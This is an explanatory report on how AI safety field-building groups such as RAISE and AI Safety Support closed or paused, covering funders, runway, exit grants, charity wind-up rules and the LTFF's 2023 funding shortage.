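# How AI safety support and field-building organizations decided to close or hand over their programs

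## How AI safety support organizations are funded and how they close

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. A number of mostly small organizations do field-building, which means bringing people into the field and equipping them through courses, career advice, shared offices, fellowships and small grants. They leave the research to others. Between 2019 and 2026, the people running several of these organizations decided to close them, pause them with no restart date, or hand a program to another group. Their options depended heavily on where their money came from and how much was left.

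### Who pays

The people who use these services rarely pay for them. Many are students or workers considering a career change, and a fee would turn away some of the people a program hopes to attract. The intended benefit also goes mostly to the wider public, who don't pay for the programs, if graduates later do useful research. Programs therefore rely on philanthropic funders, and can have no income even when they have a long waiting list.

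AI Safety Support, a small group that helped people who wanted to work in AI safety, relied almost entirely on two funders. They provided all but $25,000 of the $425,000 it had received by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, a wiki entry on the group. One of the two stopped operating four months later. Larger organizations also depend on a few funders. BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from a single funder in 2025. That is more than a third of the $71 million that its chief executive said it had raised by September 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for public grant proposals. Three years is long for a grant in this field; BlueDot's own grants to new projects, for example, cover 6 to 12 months.

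Four funders appear repeatedly in the history of these organizations. Three grew out of effective altruism or are close to it, and the fourth shares many of its concerns. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, when few others made grants in AI safety. In *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants*, its managers explained that they would keep to small projects and individuals, where they thought the fund had an advantage over other donors. They closed it in 2026, with money left and successors named. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, as its parent organization reported in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was a little over $40,000, about enough to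 support one person for part of a year.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is far larger than the LTFF. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still supply most of its money. Manifund estimated that Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety research and field-building in 2025, compared with $1.2 million from the LTFF. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which dates from 2019, distributes money mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It holds periodic funding rounds in which part-time recommenders assess applications, and it gave about $35 million in 2025.

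The Future Fund operated for the shortest time. It was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and launched in February 2022 with a plan to distribute at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

An organization that could approach all four funders had fewer than four independent chances of getting money, because the funders also fund one another. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the LTFF's managers mentioned that they had applied to the SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million to fill their own funding gap. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* notes that Open Philanthropy often donated to the LTFF too. In 2026 Moskovitz became the SFF's second funder, covering $29 million of its $63 million main round, by Manifund's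 account.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022, and the staff of its Future Fund resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed to. For a small organization, this was worse than a rejection, because a grantee with a signed commitment may have already hired people instead of looking for funding elsewhere.

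FTX's collapse also affected organizations that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy had no investments in the exchange, but within days it paused most new funding commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it explained that many more projects would apply to it now that the Future Fund was gone, so it would have to fund a smaller share of them and expected to turn down some grants it would previously have made. Its own capital had also shrunk over the year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. It expected the pause to last about a month, and it kept its existing commitments and still considered urgent requests.

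Readers of that post disagreed about what a remaining funder should do for projects that had lost FTX funding. One urged Open Philanthropy to spend considerably more over the following year. Another replied that FTX's backing did not prove a project worth funding, and that money would be better spent on about three months of support to help people move on than on another year of funding for weaker projects. A third suggested asking the old Future Fund team which grants it had been most enthusiastic about, since the grants had already been evaluated.

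### Runway, fiscal sponsors and exit grants

An organization's runway is how long it can operate on its current cash, calculated by dividing that cash by its monthly spending. A group with $300,000 that spends $25,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. The usable part is shorter because funders take time to decide. Coefficient Giving commits to answering applications for field-building work within three months. The SFF's 2026 main round closed to applicants on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, more than five months later, according to Manifund. A group that applied on the closing date with six months of cash would have had less than one month's worth left when it heard the answer, and the remaining cash would also have had to cover notice to staff and any debts. The SFF also offers faster Speculation Grants, and the head of the company that organizes its rounds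 acknowledged delays in 2026. Even so, a director who wants to close in an orderly way has to start planning while an application is still open.

Many field-building projects are too new or too small to have their own charity, so they use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants on their behalf. When a sponsored project closes, there may be no legal entity to dissolve. The staff leave, the website is no longer updated, and the sponsor still holds any remaining money under the funder's terms. The LTFF was in a similar position inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, which continued operating after the fund closed.

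Instead of simply refusing further funding, a funder can make an exit grant, a final grant that gives the recipient time to adjust before support ends. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended an exit grant of $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety, an organization that does research, field-building and advocacy, and expected the money to cover about one year of operations. The Center did not close, and three years later the SFF's organizers consulted it, as a member of an advisory panel, on grants whose merits were in dispute.

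In April 2025, Non-Trivial, which runs a free online fellowship for young people interested in research careers, received an exit grant of $916,374 over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial* grant notice. Outside AI safety, Open Philanthropy has sometimes explained why it stopped funding a group, and the reasons do not necessarily reflect badly on the group. It made a last grant of $150,000 to Future of Research, which works to improve scientific institutions, and explained that it had put less effort into science policy than planned and was not able to evaluate the group's work. Exit grants are meant to support recipients while they look for other funders. In December 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave a health charity $214,425 to cover its running costs until the following May while it did so, according to the *Charity Science Health* grant notice.

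An exit grant funds an organization for a fixed period after the funder has decided to stop supporting it. The recipient still has to decide whether to find another funder, shrink or close. Exit grants should not be counted as closures, since the Center for AI Safety received one and did not close.

### Five ways of stopping

Announcements tend to use "closing", "shutting down" and "winding down" loosely, and the differences matter for staff and users.

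Closing the legal entity is the most final step. The Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), the national regulator, says in *Wind up your charity* that a charity that winds up no longer exists, must stop all operations and can no longer raise money. It adds that giving up charitable registration does not by itself wind up the organization.

More often, an organization ends one program and continues the rest. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund but expects its overall giving to grow. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a termination procedure for organizations that are stopping all activities and tells those that are only scaling back not to use it.

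In an indefinite pause, the organizers stop work but may start again. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program. Pauses are hard to tell from closures after the fact. AI Safety Support stopped in July 2023 while waiting for a funder's decision, but its EA Forum entry lists it only as shut down.

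A handover transfers a program, its users or its funds to another organization that continues the work. Manifund reported that in September 2026 Coefficient Giving passed its program of grants for career development and career changes to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it, and now sends applicants there. Other handovers can involve little more than a mailing list or a set of course materials, so it helps to check what the new organization received in each case.

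The Future Fund collapsed. Its staff resigned after they had lost the ability to pay grants, and they could not offer their grantees a final payment or a successor.

An organization can fit more than one of these descriptions. It may dissolve its legal entity and hand over its best program in the same month, or announce a pause and then dissolve a year later.

### How much choice

A closure can be deliberate even when the organizers had no attractive alternatives. At one extreme are people with money in the bank who conclude that their time would do more good elsewhere; at the other is the Future Fund's staff. Most founders who stop are somewhere in between. For example, a founder whose main funder has declined to renew and who has three months of cash cannot continue as before, but she can still stop now and give her staff proper notice, cut salaries and apply elsewhere, look for another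 group to take over her course, or spend everything and hope. These options have very different consequences for the people who depend on her, and she has to choose under pressure.

Australian charity law draws a similar line between voluntary and forced closure. The ACNC lists being unable to get funding among the reasons a solvent charity, meaning one that can pay all its debts when they fall due, may wind up voluntarily. Compulsory winding up is for other cases, chiefly insolvency, in which a creditor can ask a court to close the charity. A group that loses its grants and stops while it can still pay its bills has therefore closed voluntarily in the legal sense.

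That is a low standard, and it leaves out the two things an outsider would most like to know, which are how many months of funding the organizers had left when they decided to close and whether a grant would have kept them going. For most closures in this field, the only account is the organizers' own posts. The organizers know the facts best, but they may also hope to apply to the same few funders again, which gives them a reason to be tactful.

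### What happens to leftover money

When a US charity dissolves, its founders cannot keep the remaining assets. A federal rule, set out in the IRS's *Charity* guidance on founding documents, requires a charity's assets to stay permanently dedicated to charitable purposes, so they must go to another such purpose or to federal, state or local government for a public purpose. On its final return, the charity describes what it distributed, when, at what market value and to whom. It must also report whether any officer, director, trustee or key employee has, or expects to have, a role or financial interest in the organization that receives the assets. If so, it must explain who is involved and in what circumstances, but this requirement does not forbid the transfer. Such connections will quite often exist in AI safety, because the field is small and the obvious successor often employs former colleagues.

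States add their own requirements. In California, home to many AI safety organizations, a nonprofit corporation's board votes to dissolve, but the dissolution isn't final until the state's Attorney General provides a letter waiving objections. Under the Attorney General's *Dissolution* guidance, a charity with assets must name each proposed recipient and the amount it would receive, explain how the recipient's purposes match or resemble the charity's, and supply three years of financial statements.

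Australian rules follow the same principle. Many charities' governing documents direct surplus assets to another charity with similar purposes. The Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission reminds directors that they must also settle debts, meet their legal obligations to employees, and tell landlords, clients and donors about the closure. The Australian Taxation Office's *Ending your organisation* (2022) adds that charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts must pass any leftover deductible gifts to another body eligible to receive them.

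A closing organization has to handle restricted grants, which funders give for a stated purpose, separately from its other money. According to Not-for-profit Law, an Australian legal service, accepting a grant generally creates a binding agreement, which may include conditions on what to do with unspent money. California requires a dissolving charity to disclose any restrictions on its assets and attach the documents that impose them. The directors therefore have to read the old grant agreements before giving the balance to a successor, and they may have to return the money or ask the funder to approve a new use.

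## RAISE: an online course stopped after funders declined (2019)

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) set out to build an online course for people who wanted to do AI safety research. Toon Alfrink started it in the Netherlands while he was a bachelor's student, and it stopped operating in June 2019 after about two years. Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), published that November, is the fullest account of why it stopped.

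### Building the course

At the time, newcomers to AI safety mostly had to learn from research papers, alone and in no set order. The wiki entry *Road To AI Safety Excellence* describes the much smoother path that RAISE's organizers imagined. Someone who had just read a popular essay on superintelligence would follow a link to a series of articles on the necessary mathematics, then take a course with automatically graded assignments and earn a certificate. A recruiter would look through the answers for promising students.

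A study group of volunteers wrote the teaching material, turning the papers on each topic into summaries, mind maps and finally lecture scripts. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, filmed the lectures. The first topic was corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. When the organizers made an early appeal for money, *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*, they had 12 scripts and one prototype lesson. That lesson had taken about three months, with each volunteer working around four hours a week. At that pace, covering all of AI safety would have taken more than five years. The organizers asked for $30,000 to fund a year of work, with a further target of another $30,000, and hoped that paid staff could finish the course in two years at most. They also said the work wasn't hard, since university lecturers often put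 courses together in a few weeks.

Alfrink later called himself naive about this. As a student assistant, he had seen a professor plan an entire course the day before it began, but that professor already had a syllabus and a well-understood topic. Alfrink had also visited Berkeley around the time he started and heard a new prediction that the singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, was only 15 years away. He felt he had to do something at once.

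More than 80 people signed up to volunteer, but most did not show up consistently, so RAISE gradually switched to paying people. Its income covered about one full-time position at a fairly low wage, and it never had more than two months of runway. Alfrink spent nearly all his time on raising money and other overhead, and had little time left to review what the others were writing.

About a year in, the project moved to the EA Hotel, a guesthouse where people working on effective altruism projects could live for free. The team grew to about four full-time equivalents and soon had a first usable version. On February 26, 2019, the organizers announced in *RAISE is launching their MVP* that lessons would start the following Monday. The course had two tracks, each taking students about one full day a week. The first covered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone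 wants from how they behave. The team had distilled this track from a set of papers, and RAISE posted its eighth and last lesson on April 22. The second covered iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for training capable AI systems in stages under human oversight, and drew largely on a series of posts by the researcher Paul Christiano.

Meanwhile, other members were writing guides to mathematics textbooks for people who lacked the background, although the group had only two months of cash. One organizer explained in *Looking for AI safety experts to provide high level guidance* that the idea had been "too good to pass up".

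### Asking funders what they would fund

Alfrink had thought the best way to win over funders was to finish the course and let them judge it. The risk was that a rejection after the launch would be harder to explain away. After the launch, a major AI safety research organization, which asked him not to name it, declined to continue its experimental funding of RAISE, and the LTFF turned down a grant application.

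Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, had already written in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report that he was skeptical of the product RAISE was developing. He was explaining a $39,000 grant to Miles, who had applied in the previous round for money to make videos with RAISE. Habryka thought Miles would do better to make his own videos, but left him free to keep working on the course.

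After the rejections, Alfrink asked the funders what version of RAISE they would fund. They answered, roughly, that they strongly agreed with the vision, but that the core product wasn't coming together well enough to justify more work on it. He also received a tentative offer of a personal grant, on the condition that he step back and think hard about what AI safety needed. He turned it down for career reasons.

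The post-mortem omits what happened between that conversation and RAISE's closure. On June 3, 2019, RAISE announced that it would spend the next year as a consultancy on AI safety education, advising grantmakers, students and founders. The team based this plan on its conversation with an LTFF grantmaker, whom they understood to want someone to study the bigger picture before building anything. In the comments, a grantmaker who was probably the same person objected that the advice had been to work out for themselves what would make AI go well, and that telling other people what to do was close to the opposite. The grantmaker added that the new plan might even be worse than the course. The team said it would revise the plan, but RAISE stopped operating that month.

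Asking funders what they would support is risky because a founder with almost no money left has a strong incentive to interpret general advice as the outline of a fundable project. The funder may not learn of the misunderstanding until the project is public.

In another conversation, someone Alfrink describes as an insider told him that AI safety needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. The insider said there was already plenty of low-quality research, and that making it easier to reach a research-level understanding would not help. Alfrink then decided to quit, saying that he was out of funding, had come to think RAISE was less important than he had believed, and was tired. He did not say which reason mattered most, and they are hard to separate because the funders' refusals both left him without funding and changed his mind about RAISE.

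Two years later, in a comment on *EA is vetting-constrained*, he gave more weight to a single funder. He had written that post anonymously in 2019, while RAISE was still looking for money. The post argued that at least 10 to 20 young organizations deserved funding and weren't getting it, partly because grantmakers had too few staff to assess them. He withheld his name to avoid jeopardizing projects that those grantmakers might fund. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that vetting was only part of the difficulty, that many of the remaining projects needed advice or a change of focus before a funder could feel comfortable with them, and that lowering the bar would probably do harm.

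In the December 2021 comment, Alfrink recalled that near the end a person in Berkeley had been funding RAISE and had talked with him for about an hour each month about whether to continue. When the funder lost confidence and stopped, Alfrink finally had the information he needed to quit, and he wondered how much longer he would otherwise have gone on. He did not say whether the funder was connected to the unnamed research organization. He suggested that other grantmakers do the same by giving first grants freely but for short periods, talking to the founder after each one, and ending the funding as soon as they stopped believing in the project.

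That is hard to reconcile with the post-mortem, where he said the short runway had drained his attention and advised founders to arrange long periods without money worries. With monthly renewals, a founder gets honest feedback early, but the runway stays short. A funder could review a project every month and still promise several months' notice before ending its funding. This would cost more but keep most of the benefit of early feedback.

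### The case against the course

Leong (2019) gave a different explanation for the closure in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?*, writing that RAISE shut down because a study had failed to show any significant improvement. He posted this on September 4, more than two months before Alfrink published his post-mortem, which does not mention a study.

RAISE did test its course, in April 2019, but did not get a positive result. The team blamed the test's design, since few people took part and nobody had measured what they knew beforehand. It said a funder's one-month deadline had left little time to do better. Without that first measurement, the test could show very little about whether the lessons worked. The test may have counted against RAISE with the funder who set the deadline, but this is a guess, and Leong's account presents this possible influence as the cause.

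The people who replied to Leong had other objections. Habryka thought the team had neither done alignment research nor mastered the technical background it was trying to teach, and so had picked obvious topics over useful ones. He liked Alfrink and thought the project had promise, but said few people had the skills to carry it out. A commenter using the name Larks had said at the time that the team was inexperienced for such a difficult project and that its roadmap was poorly calibrated.

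Alfrink largely agrees. When he announced RAISE, he had 10 to 15 hours a week to spend on it, and he had no dedicated co-founder, no connections to funders and little technical understanding of AI safety. He knew perhaps 20 people in the Dutch rationalist community, part of a movement that is interested in clear reasoning and overlaps with AI safety. In hindsight he called the project "downright quixotic", and he advised founders to acquire a network, expertise and some savings first.

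The other criticism would also apply to a more experienced team. Peter McCluskey argued that the most valuable contributions to AI safety would come from people who ask questions nobody has thought of, which is hard to teach. He thought RAISE was preparing people to become typical researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for mathematical work on AI alignment, but that MIRI needed exceptional ones. Richard Ngo questioned this because he thought typical MIRI researchers were already unusually good. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, supported helping newcomers get up to speed. He was less keen on courses in the background mathematics because they already existed and he thought knowing particular theorems mattered much less than being able to reason mathematically.

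Shah's distinction seems the most useful because it separates the parts of RAISE. The textbook guides overlapped with what universities teach, although a commenter on *Soon a weekly AI safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* thought they might still suit working professionals who could not go back to college. The lessons on alignment research had far less competition. RAISE could not show who benefited from either, because its software gave the team little idea of how much people used the course.

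### What remained

Alfrink left the course material online for anyone to reuse. He named no successor but invited people who wanted to continue production to get in touch. In July the team had gathered its guide to the prerequisites into a single post. The project's Facebook group became a place to discuss how people enter AI safety.

Miles kept making videos. The post-mortem mentions his LTFF grant among the things that followed, but if Alfrink meant the $39,000 grant, the fund had paid it in March, about three months before RAISE stopped. *Long-Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* lists another $60,000 for his videos and for helping AI safety organizations with communication. Alfrink became a software developer at a Dutch governmental bank. He still enjoyed being a founder and planned to spend five to ten years preparing for another venture.

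### A later course with existing readings

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to the top of his post-mortem, saying that AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that had started in Cambridge, looked likely to succeed where RAISE had failed. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) He thought the main reason was that the Cambridge organizers used existing readings, which made the course much easier to produce and let them concentrate on delivering it. He considered this more important than having more money, more time or more senior staff. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of using existing readings.

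The course grew out of a reading group on technical papers. Newcomers kept coming to the group, but they couldn't follow the discussion and didn't return. Ngo, by then a PhD student at Cambridge, worked with one of the organizers on a curriculum to prepare them. The course moved online because of the pandemic, and 230 people from around the world applied to its second round. Ngo explains in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* that people could read the material alone or join a discussion group. The course took about five hours a week for eight weeks.

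Alfrink's explanation is probably right but incomplete, because RAISE also used existing material. Its track on Christiano's proposal was mostly an adaptation, and its prerequisites guides pointed readers to textbooks. The Cambridge course also had Ngo, who was working on the alignment problem himself and could tell which readings mattered. Habryka had found that judgment missing at RAISE, so Alfrink may have been too quick to rule out the people involved as a factor. The discussion groups probably helped as well. The organizers put their completion rate at 75 to 80 percent, compared with about 20 percent for large open online courses, although, unlike open courses, they selected participants from a pool of applicants.

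The Cambridge organizers heard an objection that RAISE had also faced, that serious people could find and read the sources by themselves. They replied that even very capable people lose a lot of time assembling a curriculum and may miss important work. Thousands of people went on to take the course, so there was clearly demand for an introduction. McCluskey's doubt is harder to answer because, as one of the organizers has acknowledged, participants were already interested in the subject when they applied. That makes it impossible to know what they would have done without the course.

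The course later changed its name from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals and was run by the course provider BlueDot Impact. Ngo's original curriculum is still online, marked as obsolete. Student groups also use the name and the eight-week format. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a summer reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, meets weekly in small sections led by teaching assistants, with no work between meetings.

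## AI Safety Support: paused while waiting for a grant decision (2023)

AI Safety Support helped people who wanted to enter AI safety, mainly by talking with them and introducing them to each other. Linda Linsefors and JJ Hepburn started it in May 2020 and set up an Australian association for it that October. On July 30, 2023, Hepburn announced that the organization was on an "indefinite pause". It had run out of money while the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was still considering its grant application. His announcement was a few paragraphs long, and most of what is known about the decision comes from his replies to comments.

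### What it offered

Linsefors and Hepburn looked for ways to make it easier for people to do what they were already trying to do, whereas RAISE had tried to build newcomers a path through the research. Anyone could book a call with one of them. They said they didn't have all the answers but could probably offer a better map of the careers available. Twice a month they held online discussion days, with a talk followed by small-group conversations, at alternating hours so that people in both the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas could attend. In late 2020 they began matching mentors with mentees. Anyone could ask for a mentor, and the field was so new that a third-year PhD student counted as senior enough to be one.

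CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd* (2026), a profile that draws on Australian charity-register data, describes the group's principle as "helping instead of vetting". People did not have to prove their worth before they got support. That made the group welcoming to people without connections, but it also made it hard to show a funder what difference the support had made, because someone who found a research job a year after a single career call might have found it anyway.

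Hepburn and his colleagues expanded their services. They sent a newsletter and kept a long page of links to courses, research agendas, funders and job boards. They helped expand and moderate the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created. In December 2021 the group began offering free health coaching to anyone working on AI safety. In January 2023 Hepburn announced aisafety.training, which *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* describes as a database of training programs, conferences and other events.

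The group also became a fiscal sponsor for other projects, a service it had once needed itself. In its first year, a donor in Canada and another in the United States pledged money on the condition that their gifts were tax-deductible, but the new Australian association could not offer this. The founders arranged for another charity to accept donations on their behalf. They were also waiting for a fairly large donation that had been delayed with no new date, and both founders were already spending most of their working time on the project.

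### Where its money came from

The SFF and the Future Fund had each given the group $200,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry. The other $25,000 of its funding came from EA Funds, through the LTFF. With the Future Fund gone and the SFF working in periodic rounds, the LTFF was appealing because it accepted applications at any time and for almost any kind of project. Its chair believed it was the only funder that did so.

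The charity's revenue, however, rose from $154,000 in 2021 to $3 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, according to CivicGraph, presumably in Australian dollars. The charity passed most of that money on, and in 2023 it paid out $4.7 million in grants, nearly all of it abroad, according to CivicGraph's separate page on its giving (2026). It reported assets of $1.2 million, but only $27,000 remained after subtracting what it owed. The rest was probably unspent money that funders had given for particular projects.

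In June 2023, the month before Hepburn's announcement, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,240,840 to AI Safety Support for the fourth cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors. The charity hosted MATS's funds, so Hepburn could run out of money for career calls while it held more than a million dollars for MATS. He did not say whether he had asked Open Philanthropy to support the charity's own services.

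### Why Hepburn stopped

The group had already been inactive for some time when Hepburn made the pause official. He chose the word "pause" because the group might reopen in some form, perhaps with another person running it. He wrote that a lack of funding was only one factor in the decision and that he was not looking for offers of money. He said he might explain more later, but expected that he would never post anything if he waited to write a longer explanation.

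One reader asked whether he had burnt out or run out of funds, and he replied: "Yes, burnt out. Yes, lack of funds." He said that even with full funding, he would not have wanted to be running the project when it next needed money. Another reader asked whether the LTFF had turned him down. He said that it had made no decision, and that funding wouldn't help at this point.

A different commenter wrote that, as far as they knew, the group had shut down entirely for lack of funding. They added that projects are hard to restart because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. Hepburn, who made the decision, said otherwise, and his account deserves more weight. But the two accounts partly agree, since he also wrote that he had waited so long for a grant decision that the money ran out and he gave up. Funding a few months earlier might well have kept the group open, but by the end of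 July it was too late because Hepburn had had enough.

He objected to raising money again, and with a one-year grant he would have had to do so within a year. But the grant could have paid for a search for a new director. He had said he was open to someone else running the group, though no one can tell whether a successor would have come forward.

Several readers of the farewell post thought AI Safety Support was still needed, and Hepburn never suggested that other organizations had made it unnecessary. One reader described it as patching gaping holes in the field, especially for people with no connection to its inner circles, and thought demand for this help was growing as more people heard about the risks of AI. Another had hoped the group would eventually sponsor work visas in the UK, and said its absence might affect their decision to move there. People who comment on a farewell post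 are mostly those who liked the project, so their praise is weak evidence of how many users it had helped or how much.

### The donor who waited

Hepburn thought the LTFF should decide faster, but he mainly asked for better communication, which he considered much easier to fix. A few days after the announcement, he learned that the LTFF had not decided on his application because the fund was low on money. He concluded that his project must have been above the fund's normal bar, since otherwise the fund would already have rejected it.

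A few weeks before that, Hepburn had been talking to a donor who could have funded AI Safety Support for a year. By his account, the donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF had not yet decided. The donor assumed the fund had plenty of money and must know of some problem with the project. If Hepburn had known the fund's real position, he could have told the donor, who might then have helped the fund as well.

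The donor's reasoning was sensible given that assumption. A small invented example shows how much depended on it. Suppose the donor begins with a 30 percent belief that the fund has doubts about a project, meaning that it would not want to pay for the project even if it had enough money. Suppose also that a well-financed fund is slow to answer in 60 percent of the cases where it has doubts, because its managers keep investigating, and in 20 percent of the cases where it has none. Out of 1,000 such applications, 300 would raise doubts and 700 would not. The fund would be silent on 180 of the first group and 140 of the second. The probability that a silent fund has doubts is then:

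0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32, or about 56 percent.

Silence has nearly doubled the donor's suspicion. A fund that is short of cash may behave quite differently. It can reject weak applications quickly, since rejecting them costs nothing, and hold on to good ones until it can afford them. If it is silent on only 10 percent of the applications it doubts and on 60 percent of the others, the calculation becomes:

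0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.03 / 0.45, or about 7 percent.

The same silence is now strong evidence in the project's favor. A donor who does not know which kind of fund this is has to average over both. If both are equally likely, the probability of doubts is about 27 percent, slightly below the donor's initial estimate. On these numbers, silence is evidence against the project only if the donor thinks the chance of a cash shortage is less than about 44 percent. Hepburn's donor apparently put that chance close to zero.

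If a fund loses track of applications regardless of their quality, a donor learns nothing from a delay and should keep their estimate at 30 percent. Donors may also wait, even if they have no suspicions about the project, because they would rather not pay for something another funder is about to cover. Hepburn's comments are the only evidence of what this donor thought, and he mentioned only the assumed concerns.

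### Shortage and delay at the LTFF

*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that the fund was short of money. Its reserves on July 3, 2023 were $992,870.53, enough for about one month at that spring's spending rate of about $1 million a month. The fund's managers had already raised their standards at the end of 2022, to a level that would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year. Now they had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that met the higher standard.

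AI Safety Support's application was probably part of that hold, although the fund did not comment publicly on the case. The hold also fits the assumption in the second calculation, because the managers were delaying projects they wanted to fund. But some of the fund's silence was accidental. In the comments on the report, one person who had applied at the end of April said they had received neither a rejection nor notice of a hold, and had emailed twice without getting a reply. Someone answering for the fund apologized for the delay and for missing the emails. If applications could go unanswered by accident, the fund's silence was weaker evidence of approval than Hepburn believed.

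In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023), Asya Bergal, the fund's outgoing chair, described what caused the delays. The fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020, compared with 878 applications and 263 grants in the year to March 2023. The managers who assessed them generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on top of other jobs, and EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, had one full-time employee. Bergal had replaced three fixed rounds a year with an application form that was always open. She thought this had brought in good projects that other funders missed, but it also gave the part-time managers many separate deadlines to track.

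FTX's collapse then increased the number of applications. It also made each decision harder, because the field had less money, and left at least one manager extremely busy with the aftermath. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, and Bergal noted that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time.

Bergal took much of the blame and apologized to applicants. She changed the form to warn that the fund might miss their deadlines and to encourage people with urgent requests to apply elsewhere too. That advice was reasonable, but it would not have solved Hepburn's problem, because he had found another possible funder, who was waiting for the LTFF's decision. It would have been more useful to send him a message saying that his project met the fund's standards but that the fund could not currently afford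 it, because he could have shown that to the donor.

The shortage was partly a side effect of a plan to make the LTFF more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40 to 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022, by the fund managers' estimates. Open Philanthropy now offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million, instead of fixed grants. In an August 2023 appeal for donations, fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch 2023) estimated that the fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over the next six months and could expect about $700,000 from individuals, or $2.1 million with the match, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. Zhang also blamed the FTX crash and the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency, which had left regular donors with less to give.

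The appeal said one reason to support the fund was that its managers were aware of information cascades, in which people copy one another's judgments instead of making their own. Hepburn's donor had copied what they took to be the fund's judgment, but the fund had not made that judgment.

By September 13 the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the LTFF, or $3.3 million with matching, and Linch considered the fund no longer very short of money for the next six months. Donors had used up the match by December 21, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023). Hepburn had announced the pause about six weeks before the fund's finances recovered. He said he would not have restarted the group even then.

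### What continued

The announcement covered only the group's own services. AI Safety Support Ltd, the charity, would continue to support other projects, and Hepburn expected none of them to be affected. Of the projects whose funding can be traced, MATS was by far the best funded. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,538,000 to the charity for MATS's third cohort. In November 2023, about four months after the announcement, it recommended a further $732,631 for the winter program, which the charity ran with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports academic researchers. According to Open Philanthropy, BERI received its own, larger share of $2,641,368 for the collaboration.

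MATS became a separate organization the following year. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $2,381,609 to the charity in May 2024, while Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $3,382,029 to MATS Research in June. Each notice describes a pair of grants for the same programs, so the two totals may partly record the same money and can't safely be added together. The charity was still receiving grants for MATS in October 2024, when Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) lists $709,567 for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research.

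After that the money went to MATS Research. Open Philanthropy reported that MATS received $2,321,550 in 2025 for the research costs of its winter cohort. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23,648,000 over two years, dated May 2025, but the site marks that record as having failed a source check.

Hepburn moved into fiscal sponsorship full time. By 2025 he was chief executive of Ashgro, a US charity with a small remote team that handles accounting, grants, expenses and staffing for AI safety projects. Ashgro can solve the problem that he and Linsefors had with their American donor in 2020. The organizers of AISafety.info and the research group Timaeus both recommend it in Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, but Ashgro has reason to choose favorable testimonials for its own website.

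Fiscal sponsorship also brings in income, which career calls do not. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue, or $15,000 to $30,000 on a $300,000 grant. A student considering a career change could not pay nearly that much. Ashgro still depends on the field's funders, because its fees come out of their grants, but it does not have to persuade any one of them to renew a grant for its own salaries. Hepburn had said that he did not want to face another round of fundraising, and the work suits someone in that position, though he did not give this as his reason for choosing Ashgro.

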